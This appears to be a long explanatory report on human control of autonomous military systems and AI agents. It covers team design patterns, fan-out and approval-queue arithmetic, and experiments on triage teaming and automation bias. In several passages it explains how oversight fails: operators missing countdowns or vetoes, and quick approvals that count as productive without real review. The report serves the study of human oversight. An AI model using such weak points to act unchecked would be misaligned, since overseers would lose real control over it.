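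Suppose an officer shouts an order to the deck party to fight a fire. IMMENS still counts these sailors as available for the helicopter and proposes a plan that relies on them. The plan will fail when the helicopter arrives, even if the utility function is excellent and the managers negotiated perfectly. The command team can catch the mistake only if it heard the order or notices that the deck is empty.

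Requiring the crew to type every order into the system would keep the plan correct but slow everyone down in an emergency. In 2022, Barnhoorn and colleagues assumed that machines could not discuss complex problems in human language. Language models now can, so a newer version of the system might listen to the crew and update the plan. It would have to distinguish orders from suggestions in a noisy room, and it would miss gestures such as nods.

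### Drawing who does what

Designers use team design patterns at an earlier stage, when they decide how people and machines will share a job. A pattern is a reusable solution to a recurring problem, usually with a simple diagram. In the diagrams of van Diggelen and colleagues, round figures are people and angular ones are machines. Red blocks with an exclamation mark are tasks that involve moral decisions, and a thick arrow shows when one arrangement replaces another.

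They illustrate the method with a drone that surveys an area at low altitude, where civilians may turn up. In one pattern, a person monitors the drone and takes over when civilians appear, choosing between a thorough search and the civilians' privacy. In another, the person forbids low flight over civilians before the mission, and the drone obeys the rule. In a third, the drone recognises that the situation is morally sensitive and leaves the decision to a person. To draw any of these patterns, designers have to specify who should notice the civilians, which a phrase such as "human on the loop" leaves open.

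Van Diggelen and colleagues stress that patterns support human control without guaranteeing it. The arrow in the diagram shows control passing to a person, but someone still has to make sure that the person is free, informed and not taken by surprise.

Before committing to any particular pattern, the same researchers tested what it was like to work in a mixed team. Eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town where dog-shaped robots helped them search for victims of an explosion. The soldiers felt less in control when they didn't know what an out-of-sight robot was doing. But several did not want to gain control by approving many of the robot's actions, because that would add to their workload. The researchers added requirements to show each robot's location and activity and to limit communication. These two requirements conflict, especially with five robots.

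### Five patterns of control

*Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) sets out five patterns and examines what each requires of the people in charge.

| Pattern | What people need | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time control | An accurate picture of the machine and its surroundings | One operator flies a small reconnaissance drone |
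| Distributed real-time control | A complete picture across the group, though each person may have only part of it | A pilot, a sensor operator, a mission coordinator and an analyst run a Reaper drone |
| Prior control | The ability to foresee the morally important situations | A Harpy munition searches for a specified type of radar for up to two hours |
| Goal-based control | The same foresight, and an understanding of how the machine turns goals into actions | A fictional microdrone hunts a person from a photograph |
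| Human-machine teaming | Justified trust, built up over time | Two soldiers and two robots search a house |

The researchers consider some systems in the table controllable. They argue that the Harpy's user can be in control because the instructions are detailed, the search is short and the weapon is not meant for towns. The microdrone fails their test because its operator could hardly predict how it would treat bystanders or people who look like the target. They considered full teaming "not yet feasible", a judgement that predates the AI agents of 2026.

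The patterns are ordered by complexity, not merit. A need for radio silence favours the later patterns, as do the pressures that already push armed forces away from remote control. High risk and unpredictable surroundings favour the earlier ones. War often brings all of these conditions at once, so real-time control can be impractical in the same situations where prior control is unsafe.

Van Diggelen and colleagues also warn that responsibility becomes harder to assign as the number and diversity of people in control grow, and that indirect control makes responsibility easier to evade. In the case of the unwatched road, the commander and the medic both gave their machines goals in advance, so the commander could foresee what the drone would do only by understanding the road, the drone and the orders that the medic would give twenty minutes later. The second pattern has several people in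 control, but it assumes that they communicate while the machine acts. None of the five examples has machines passing tasks to each other.

Other researchers have taken up the method. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) suggests using team design patterns to modernise how military headquarters staff work with AI.

### Newer prototypes and stronger tests

TNO's follow-up, *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), applies the patterns to fleets of uncrewed boats. It takes a NASA scale of eight levels of automation and names each level, from "Human" to "Mission delegation". It then compares levels 4 and 6 in a scenario with increasing time pressure. At level 4 the software proposes tasks and a person selects one, while at level 6 the software acts on goals and a person can intervene only after it has started.

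Two naval experts saw strengths in both and had no clear favourite. The researchers then mixed the levels and showed the result to two more experts, who also preferred different levels for different stages of a decision. In the mixed pattern, the software gathers and interprets information largely by itself, then ranks possible actions for a person to judge. It carries out routine manoeuvres without approval but needs it for anything critical to safety.

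The detailed design weakens that last safeguard. For critical actions, the system waits for explicit approval or for a visible countdown to run out. If an operator is busy with another boat and misses the countdown, the action goes ahead without explicit approval. Designers can prevent a critical task from being switched to fully autonomous execution during a mission, but this doesn't remove the countdown. Van Tuijn and colleagues warn that operators may lose track of who is in control, and say further assessment must establish whether the pattern has the benefits they claim.

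Controlled experiments can test such claims better than workshops can. Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation*, had expert German Air Force pilots test their most promising approach to supervising several uncrewed vehicles. *How different delegation forms can preserve control in Human Machine Teams* (2023), a thesis from Radboud University, compared delegation by play, by task and by goal in a simulated kitchen, where the AI teammate's abilities were impaired to different degrees. Each form had its own strengths and weaknesses in performance, trust, experienced control and responsibility. Kitchen work is very different from operating a frigate, but unlike the IMMENS workshops, the thesis tested what happens when the machine is not capable enough for its task.

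According to TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications*, people and robots already use a prototype delegation system, and a laboratory test can measure the degree of human control. TNO has also tested ways of organising a whole crew, in a simulator study with the Dutch navy and the maritime research institute MARIN that Van den Oever and Heeman (2026) describe in *Crewed–Uncrewed Teaming*. In the simulation, twelve naval professionals took a future frigate and four autonomous vessels across the Mediterranean and had to deal with a suspicious ship and a propulsion failure on one of the vessels.

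MARIN (2026) compared a crew of six operators in four locations, including an analyst on shore who provided technical support, with a crew of four in two locations. In the preliminary results, the larger crew had a lower workload, coordinated more smoothly and performed better. This is encouraging for distributed teams, but the larger crew also had specialised workstations, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of distribution from the benefit of extra people and equipment. The number of vessels didn't vary, so the results don't show how many more either crew could have handled.

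## How many machines people can direct: calculations and experiments

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can keep working effectively. Engineers estimate it from two lengths of time. Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably while nobody attends to it, and interaction time is how long the person then needs to put it right. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reviews earlier simulations in which operators controlled from one to 12 uncrewed aircraft and from one to eight ground vehicles. Differences in neglect time and interaction time help to explain this wide range. Because shorter interactions raise fan-out, a team can reach a high number simply by giving each decision less thought.

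### Neglect time and interaction time

Suppose a drone can search an area by itself for 180 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of an operator's attention. After dealing with it, the operator has 180 seconds free, which is enough to spend 30 seconds on each of six other drones before the first one needs help again. The operator can therefore direct seven drones:

FO = NT/IT + 1 = 180/30 + 1 = 7

Each drone takes 30 of every 210 seconds, or a seventh of the operator's attention. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich call the share of a person's attention spent instructing a robot "robot attention demand".

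The figure of seven drones assumes an operator who never rests, has no other work and always knows which drone needs help next. Soldiers usually have other work, and if they can give the drones only a third of their attention, they can direct two instead of seven. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, report early results from a US Army research programme in which soldiers' main tasks severely limited their ability to supervise even one uncrewed vehicle.

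### Robots in a maze

Neglect time was hard to measure. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood first put simulated robots at random places in a maze and timed how long they ran before getting stuck. This gave figures that were too high, because people did not wait for a robot to get stuck. They redirected it when they saw a dead end ahead, or gave it short, safe errands because they didn't trust it to get round obstacles. Olsen and Wood therefore used "activity time", which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their version of the formula divides activity time by interaction time.

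To measure fan-out itself, the experimenters gave each person 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were moving on average. Eight people at a time raced to find ten targets in a series of mazes. All the robots had the same controls but differed in how they dealt with obstacles.

| Robot | At an obstacle | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 |
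| Bounce | Bounces off and keeps trying | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plan | Plans a way round what it can sense | 5.11 | 9.09 |

A claim that "one operator can control nine robots" means little without a description of the robots, their surroundings and the screen. The same controls gave a fan-out of about one and a half or about nine, depending on the robot and the maze. When the researchers tripled the speed of the simple robots, fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, so people could not keep even one robot going all the time. On a lower-resolution display that forced people to scroll, the planning robots' fan-out fell from 5.11 to 3.97.

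Motivation also affected the results. In earlier trials, some paid students made little effort, and fan-out was often low. It was much higher when Olsen and Wood ran the trials as races with cash prizes. An operator on a long night watch may behave more like the students in the earlier trials.

These figures count moving robots. They don't show whether the person knew where a robot was or what it was about to do, which matters more for control.

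### What waiting does to the number

Cummings and Mitchell argued that the usual formula assumes a perfect operator. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so when two drones need help at once, one has to wait. A drone also waits when the operator hasn't noticed its problem. Cummings and Mitchell add both kinds of waiting time (WT) to the interaction time:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

For the drone with a neglect time of 180 seconds and an interaction time of 30, the number falls quickly.

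| Waiting time | Calculation | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180/30 + 1 | 7 |
| 15 seconds | 180/45 + 1 | 5 |
| 30 seconds | 180/60 + 1 | 4 |
| 60 seconds | 180/90 + 1 | 3 |

The formula counts each second a drone waits as a second of the operator's attention. This is reasonable for problems the operator has missed, but harsher on queues, because an operator who keeps one drone waiting is usually busy with another, and the formula already counts that time. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result only as an upper limit.

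They tested the idea on 12 people, nine of them serving officers or trainees in the US officer training corps. None had operational experience with drones. After up to two hours of training, each person supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences, in two half-hour sessions. One session contained seven events that required a change of plan and the other contained 13. The participants used one of four displays, with three people on each:

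- A table of times and targets.
- A timeline with the same information.
- A timeline that also flagged busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule.
- A timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

Unnoticed problems caused an average of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 35 seconds for queues. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the busier session into the formula, predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. A fall of that size would reduce the seven drones in the example to between two and four.

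People using the display that recommended changes became absorbed in perfecting the schedule when they had nothing else to do. They lost track of the aircraft and could not effectively control even the four they had. The comparison between displays is weak because only three people used each one. But most of the waiting in both the quieter and the busier session came from problems that people missed.

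Even with automatic firing, operators missed enough problems to lower predicted capacity by 36%. A veto works only if someone notices in time that it is needed, so an operator who misses other problems may well miss that too.

### The arithmetic of approval

The same reasoning applies to machines that stop and ask for permission. Suppose 20 agents each ask once every five minutes and a person needs 30 seconds to review a request. Four requests then arrive every minute and need 120 seconds of review, which is full-time work for two people.

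In practice, two reviewers would not be enough. They would have no slack, so any run of difficult requests would create a queue they might never clear. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Three reviewers would each be busy 67% of the time, just under that limit.

An organisation that can't afford three reviewers can ask for quicker reviews. At five seconds per review, the 20 agents would take up a third of one person's time, so that person could in theory handle 60. The calculation is the same whether the reviewer has understood a request or merely clicked on it, so the operator in the town who has five seconds to approve each strike would count as highly productive. Fan-out therefore needs a minimum review time from another source, such as a test of how long people need to spot a bad request.

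### More autonomy, harder decisions

Designers can also raise fan-out by making machines that can work unattended for longer. If the drone can work alone for 600 seconds instead of 180, the original formula gives 600/30 + 1 = 21 drones.

But the interaction time may rise above 30 seconds. The drone's software now handles the easy problems, so the operator gets only the ones it can't solve. The operator has also spent the last ten minutes on 20 other drones, and first has to work out what this one was doing. If catching up and solving the problem together take two minutes, fan-out is 600/120 + 1 = 6, one fewer than before the improvement. An operator who still spends only 30 seconds on each problem can keep all 21 drones going, but will understand less about each decision.

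Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing the robot that needs attention, recalling its situation, solving its problem and giving the command. They expect choosing and recalling to take longer as the number of robots grows, and their results give some support to this. When they slowed the bouncing robots, people kept 4.4 of them moving instead of 1.6, and the estimated effort per interaction was almost 40% higher.

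In the first two maze competitions, the effort per interaction was statistically the same for all three types of robot, so the tests don't show that smarter robots bring harder problems. But the simulated robots never crashed, and every problem in the maze was an obstacle, which takes a different kind of help from the kind a drone needs when it can't tell whether a truck belongs to a hospital.

Software can shorten the interaction by recommending an answer, but the person still has to judge the recommendation. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a simulated battlefield task in which wrong advice did more harm when the software was usually right. This is an example of automation bias.

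They also describe a way to help operators only when they are struggling. In another simulation, participants supervised one air and one ground vehicle while answering messages and watching a map for changes. In one condition, software took over identifying targets only if a participant had noticed fewer than half of the map changes. Participants noticed more changes in this condition than when the software took over regardless of their performance. Both kinds of help lowered their workload compared with doing everything by hand.

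This method lets the machine decide when to take over a task. Letting the operator decide instead makes the machine more predictable but gives an already busy person another decision to make. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend that such systems should at first ask permission, or at least announce the change so that the operator can stop it. In a team with several operators, the others would also need the announcement to know whether the operator or the machine was identifying the targets.

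### Plays in the laboratory

Plays should reduce interaction time because one order can start a sequence of actions. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues tested this in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision of multiple robots* (2005), using RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants directed up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. They could call plays, steer the robots from point to point by hand, or do both.

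In the first of three experiments, the play-based interface raised the success rate and shortened missions when participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, participants did best when they could switch between plays and manual control, though this slightly increased their workload. Manual control is useful when no play fits, the situation that worried the naval experts who assessed IMMENS.

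The third experiment compared eight interfaces. Furukawa's *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* explains that they differed in the kind of order an operator could give and in how many robots received it. An order could be a point to move to, a play such as "patrol border", or a "super-play" such as "offense" that combined several plays. It could go to one robot, to a group the operator chose, or to the whole team. Flexible interfaces let the operator choose the kind of order, the number of robots, or both.

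People performed better with the flexible interfaces when they directed four robots, but not when they directed eight. Participants also reported a significantly higher workload with eight robots, and Furukawa suggests that the effort of choosing among so many options cancelled out the benefit. Miller expects a supervisor's workload to fall as the machine receives more authority, but the RoboFlag result suggests that deciding how much authority to give, and to which robots, adds to that workload.

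Furukawa tested this explanation with a computer model of the operator, running it 1,000 times for each interface. The model's workload closely followed the participants' ratings for most of the interfaces. However, Furukawa had assumed that operators would need to intervene about twice as often with eight robots and would take longer to decide when they had more options. The model shows that the explanation is consistent with the results, but Furukawa had already built much of the explanation into these assumptions. For two interfaces, the match improved only after Furukawa changed an assumption.

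Researchers who wanted to develop delegation were cautious about these experiments. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, said the work had "partially validated" delegation on a relatively simple task. They wanted tests in realistic military scenarios, partly to look for drawbacks such as time lost switching between tasks. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo described the evidence as preliminary and asked whether the benefits would persist under high workload and stress.

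A later US Air Force project used plays with more machines. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, combined plays with software that allocated vehicles, planned routes and recommended courses of action. They concluded from their evaluation that the system helped users effectively manage a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base.

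The Air Force result with twelve vehicles is compatible with the trouble people had directing eight robots in RoboFlag. The Air Force system took over much of the planning, and a vehicle patrolling a base may need attention less often than a robot whose opponents are trying to take its flag. The operator's job also shifted from working out a plan towards judging one the software had prepared, and the number of vehicles doesn't measure how well the operator did that.

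### Sharing machines between operators

Several operators can divide the machines among themselves or share them all. In the earlier example of 20 agents and three reviewers, if each reviewer is responsible for a third of the requests, one may have a long queue while another has nothing to do. Nobody is idle while a request is waiting if all three take requests from one queue.

Standard queueing formulas give the size of the difference. The figures below assume that requests arrive at random, that agents continue other work while they wait, and that review times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution.

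| Arrangement | Average review | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer has a third of the requests | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| One shared queue | 30 seconds | 13 seconds |
| One shared queue | 35 seconds | 32 seconds |
| One shared queue | 40 seconds | 96 seconds |

Sharing cuts the average wait from 60 seconds to 13 if reviews take no longer than before. But reviewers who share agents know each agent less well, and may need to find out what it has been doing and what a colleague has already told it. If this adds five seconds to a review, the wait is still roughly half as long as with separate queues. If it adds ten seconds, the wait is longer than with separate queues, because the three reviewers are now busy almost 90% of the time and have little spare time to clear a backlog.

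Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied several people supervising a set of independent robots, first in an experiment with human participants and then in a computer simulation. The experiment suggested that operators who coordinate may have spare capacity. The simulation gave evidence that they may be more effective when working below their maximum. Giving idle operators more robots could therefore make the team less effective.

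Whetten and colleagues also found limits that came from the task and its surroundings. One was task saturation, when the job has no use for more robots. Olsen and Wood had met this problem in their maze, where robots that all started in one corner got in each other's way, and extra operators would not have helped. Whetten and colleagues also found that performance was related to how far operators specialised in particular tasks, so a team's results depend on how the operators divide the work as well as on how many there are.

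With a planning agent, Roth and Schulte's pilots tended to answer other users' requests about a third faster but to lose track of where the drones were, although neither trend was statistically significant. In the example, cutting the interaction time by a third would raise fan-out from 7 to 180/20 + 1 = 10. If the operator then noticed problems later, ten seconds of extra waiting would bring fan-out back to 7, so answering faster helps only if the operator keeps track of the machines.

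Operators who share machines also need to see each other's work. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, by Frost, Ruff and Behymer, describes a display that lists each task's priority, how recent it is, who has it and whether it is finished. Their evaluation found that critical information was still too hard to reach, especially details of what the vehicles were doing. Every extra step needed to find such details adds to interaction time, as in the shared queue.

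### When machines depend on each other

Cummings and Mitchell's formula is for vehicles of the same kind that work independently. Machines that pass tasks to each other don't fit that description. Suppose an operator who redirects one drone has to spend five seconds checking the effect on each of the others. With n drones, the interaction time becomes 30 + 5(n − 1) seconds. The original formula, without waiting time, is then:

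n = 180/(30 + 5(n − 1)) + 1

The solution is about 4.7, so the operator can direct four drones instead of seven. Greater autonomy also helps less than it would if the drones were independent. With a neglect time of 600 seconds, the solution is about 9.4, compared with 21 for independent drones.

Neglect time also becomes less predictable. The commander who sent the scout drone to watch the road expected to leave it alone for three hours, but the ground robot's request drew it away after 25 minutes. The commander could not have predicted this from the drone's reliability. To estimate how long they can safely ignore a machine, operators in such a team need to know which requests it may receive from other people and machines.

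### Talking to the machines

Language models make it easier to give orders, since an operator can say "check the bridge" instead of working through menus. This alone would raise the older fan-out estimates only a little, because Olsen and Wood found that giving the command is a minor part of the interaction when someone directs several robots. If the command takes five of the 30 seconds of interaction, removing it raises fan-out from 7 to 180/25 + 1 = 8.2.

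A model that also summarised each drone's situation and proposed a solution could save much more time. If the operator needed only ten seconds to read the summary and agree, fan-out would be 19. Ten seconds is enough only if the summary includes anything that would change the operator's mind. An operator who also checks the drone's pictures will need more time, and fan-out will fall.

The older experiments can't show how often people would check. Many participants were students, the sessions were short, and the simulated machines followed fixed rules. Nobody worked with the same machines for months, long enough to learn when to trust a summary. Newer research has not filled that gap. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies with human participants, published between 2007 and 2024, and found that researchers had paid little attention to how teams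 develop over the long term. The review includes studies of one person working with one agent, which is much simpler than several people sharing a fleet.

Most of these experiments measured how fast people worked, how many missions succeeded or how many robots kept moving. A test of control could freeze the simulation, as Roth and Schulte did, and ask operators not only where each machine was but also what it was doing, whose order it was following and whether they would have approved. An operator could probably answer correctly for fewer machines than the fan-out.

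## Experiments on whether the human decision is still a decision

An operator can know what a machine is doing, have the authority to overrule it, and still go along with it every time. Some experimenters have therefore studied people's decisions, including how often people change their minds on a machine's advice and whether they regard the outcome as their own. TNO ran the experiments closest to human-autonomy teams, in a simulated hospital.

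### Triage with an artificial colleague

Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, asked seven health professionals to triage patients in a simulated pandemic. In each round, 16 patients arrived, and the participant had to send each one to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. The guidelines could not settle every case, so participants sometimes had to rely on their own values.

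After a first round alone, the participants worked with a software agent in three team designs.

| Design | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends a treatment and gives survival chances | Decides on every patient |
| Divided work | Takes routine patients and passes on morally difficult ones | Decides on the difficult patients and can reassign any patient |
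| Autonomy | Decides on every patient, using values the person stated beforehand | Watches, with no power to overrule |

When the agent only advised, all seven participants felt strongly responsible for the patients, with an average rating of 4.58 out of 5. The average fell to 4.16 when participants and the agent divided the work. With so few people, that difference means little by itself, but the interviews were consistent with it. Participants felt responsible for their own decisions and not for the agent's. They felt least responsible in the third design, which all of them found uncomfortable.

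Although the agent handled some of the patients, most participants felt they had to keep watching all of them, because each intensive-care bed the agent gave out left one fewer for their own patients. They found this too much to do properly. Two others trusted the agent to apply the values they had given it and concentrated on their own patients.

In the autonomous design, people could influence decisions only by answering questions about their values beforehand. None of them felt that this gave them control, even those who saw that the agent was following their answers. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that people feel less control and less responsibility when the consequences of their choices come late. But this design also took away the power to overrule the agent, and every participant used it last, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of delay. For the commander who sets limits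 in the evening, a way to stop the machines the next morning might restore a sense of responsibility if the missing veto caused the problem, but it would not be enough if delay did.

The agent could also explain a decision, for example by listing the facts that had weighed most in it. Participants later called the explanations useful, but they seldom read them under time pressure. One said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients."

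Many participants changed their decision when the agent's advice differed from their own view. They thought the advice represented what doctors generally do, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best". The researchers had actually based the advice on the judgements of ten people who were not medical experts. An explanation might have corrected this misplaced trust, but people who trust an adviser that much have little reason to read one.

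### Felt control and actual control

Felt control is a person's sense of being in charge, while actual control is the difference the person can make to what happens. In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both. Twenty-one people with no medical background did the triage task with all three team designs, in a random order for each participant.

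Participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the designs, but the results did. Teams followed the guidelines more often, and more simulated patients survived, when the agent advised the participant or shared the work than when it decided alone. People in the autonomous design could not change any decisions once the round had begun, yet they did not report significantly less control than people who had decided on every patient themselves. A larger study might have found a modest difference, but a questionnaire would still have been a poor way to detect that these people could not intervene.

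One questionnaire item asked whether "my decisions" had led to a good distribution of care. The researchers point out that someone who had no control but liked the agent's choices could agree with it.

The measure of guideline compliance has a different weakness, which is that it reflects the quality of the decisions as well as who controlled them. Participants working alone controlled every decision but followed the guidelines no more often than the autonomous agent did. An ambulance nurse with over 20 years of experience had judged in advance which treatments complied, looking at one patient at a time without knowing how many beds were left. A participant who sent a fairly fit but severely ill patient to the ward, to save the last intensive-care bed for someone sicker, would have counted as breaking the guidelines, even though the choice may have served their purpose.

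The researchers also tried to measure whether decisions reflected each participant's moral values. Before the team rounds, participants said whether age, gender, family situation and profession should affect who gets a scarce bed, and in which direction. In the autonomous design, the agent turned their answers into a score:

triage score = severity of symptoms (1 to 3) + priority (−1 to +1)

Patients who scored 3 or more went to intensive care, those who scored at least 2 but less than 3 went to the ward, and the rest were sent home. In the researchers' example, a participant favours older people, women, married people and care workers. An unmarried 28-year-old male librarian arrives with low fitness and moderate symptoms, worth 2 points. His personal characteristics and low fitness give him a priority of −0.8, which reduces his score to 1.2. He is sent home, although his symptoms alone would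 have got him a ward bed.

These few answers have large consequences, yet the measure showed no relationship between participants' values and the teams' decisions in any design. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that their blunt questions did not make people reflect. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the autonomous design the agent applied the answers by formula, however little thought participants had given them. Either the shortage of beds masked the answers' effect or the measure failed to detect it.

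Other experiments favour keeping the person closely involved. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, 72 participants fought simulated fires with agents that could allocate moral decisions to themselves or to the human. Moral trust, agreement with the agent and meaningful human control were all higher with the less autonomous agent. A Delft dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, found early evidence that people judge more accurately how far to trust an agent when they act jointly with it.

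The kitchen experiment in *How different delegation forms can preserve control in Human Machine Teams*, a student thesis, made the machine perform worse. This is a useful method because a person whose trust does not change when the machine's performance drops is not judging it by what it does. The thesis concluded that designers must address the weaknesses of delegation by task, by play and by goal before people can have effective control, appropriate trust and an accurate sense of who is responsible.

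### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example if the operator in the town approved a strike on a school bus. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, for example if a commander took the scout drone's silence as proof that the road was empty.

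In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed such errors in aviation, medicine and the armed forces. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed the errors to how people allocate attention. If so, telling operators to be careful will not help much when their other work takes up all their attention.

People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, by rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable than they are. Experiments have to account for both mistakes, since someone who rejects all advice will never follow a wrong recommendation.

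The largest military test is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

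Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. If right and wrong advice were equally common, the advice would have contradicted the first answer about half the time. If participants also switched only when contradicted, they would have changed their answer in nearly half of the disagreements.

With an AI adviser, the switching rate was 20% among participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by a technology but not enough to see its limits. Participants also switched more often when they read that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", although this description had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

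These figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they do not measure automation bias directly. In the practice rounds, participants got an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft right, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who do barely better than guessing have good reason to listen to a well-tested system. An additional analysis of whether the switches helped came closer to measuring bias. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the switches made by those with the least background in AI were improvements, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. Knowing about AI may therefore help people choose when to follow it.

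Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to both automation bias and algorithm aversion, which is encouraging because officers may soon have to judge such recommendations in war. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education as a reason but say they can't prove it. Another possible reason is that the cadets took the test in May 2025, about two years or more after the public did, and many people got used to AI chatbots in between. The cadets also identified aircraft in a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, without the pressure an officer faces in the middle of an attack.

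### Advice from language models

A language model can support its advice with reasons and sources, which give the user more to dispute than an aircraft label does. The best tests of such advice come from medicine, where the right answer is usually easier to establish than on a battlefield.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries on 16 written questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The revisions corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

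The sources made a big difference to whom the physicians believed.

| Situation | No source seemed to support the model | At least one source seemed to support the model |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopts the model's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician keeps own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer from the model when it seemed to have no support. But when a source appeared to back the wrong answer, they gave up their own correct one in 15 of 23 cases. This failure is harder to detect than that of an operator who approves everything in five seconds, because reading the evidence and then changing one's mind is what advocates of human oversight ask for.

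The second row is based on only 48 decisions. The experimenters also did not assign convincing and unconvincing sources at random, so the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. The study used the open-weight model Llama 4 Scout, and newer models make fewer mistakes. In the same paper, GPT-5 with the same search system answered 93% of a larger set of multiple-choice questions correctly. People who use a more accurate model have fewer chances to be misled, but they also get less practice in spotting mistakes.

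*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on using language models for medical second opinions, summarises trials of physicians working with AI. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although the model did well by itself. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. But physicians using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. On average, the physician's part in the decision may therefore add little accuracy. There are still reasons to keep it, such as having someone to answer for the result, but an organisation that keeps a person for safety needs evidence that the person catches the machine's errors.

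The apparent severity of automation bias depends heavily on how researchers count it. In a randomised trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports harm from adopting a wrong AI answer in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so harm occurred in 10% of the cases where it could have. The lower figure matters to patients because it reflects both the AI's reliability and the pathologist's vigilance, but the higher figure is more informative about the quality of human control.

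Explanations do not reliably prevent over-reliance on a machine's recommendations. *AI Consilium* reports a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the answer was easier than solving the problem. An explanation that points to a truck's hospital markings could help an operator who can zoom in on the picture, but not one who sees only a small cropped image.

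Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's advice. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance but does not remove it. Chanda's physicians all committed to an answer first and still gave up correct ones. Deciding first also takes more time, so the operator in the town could hardly do it within five seconds.

### Responsibility when people share a decision

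Experiments can show whether people feel responsible for a machine's action and whom others blame for it, but not whether anyone deserves that blame, which is the problem of the responsibility gap. In the triage study, the professionals felt responsible only for their own decisions, even though the researchers had told them they were responsible and should stay critical. This is a practical problem because a person who does not feel responsible for an agent's decisions has less reason to check them.

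The follow-up study found that participants felt less moral strain when the agent decided for them. They may have been distancing themselves from the outcome, but the wording of the questionnaire may also have contributed to the result. One of the statements they rated was about having "had to make choices" they would be reluctant to make in real life, and in the autonomous design they had made no choices about individual patients.

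Observers may also judge supervisors more leniently than people who act. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes were the same. If this applies to weapons, an operator who fails to stop a strike may get less blame than one who approves it. An organisation could then reduce the blame its operators receive, and perhaps their own sense of responsibility, just by replacing an approval button with a veto button. But the operator may take the blame in either case, as the idea of the moral crumple zone suggests. An experiment could test this by showing observers two versions of the same strike, one in which the operator has an approval button and one in which the operator has a veto button.

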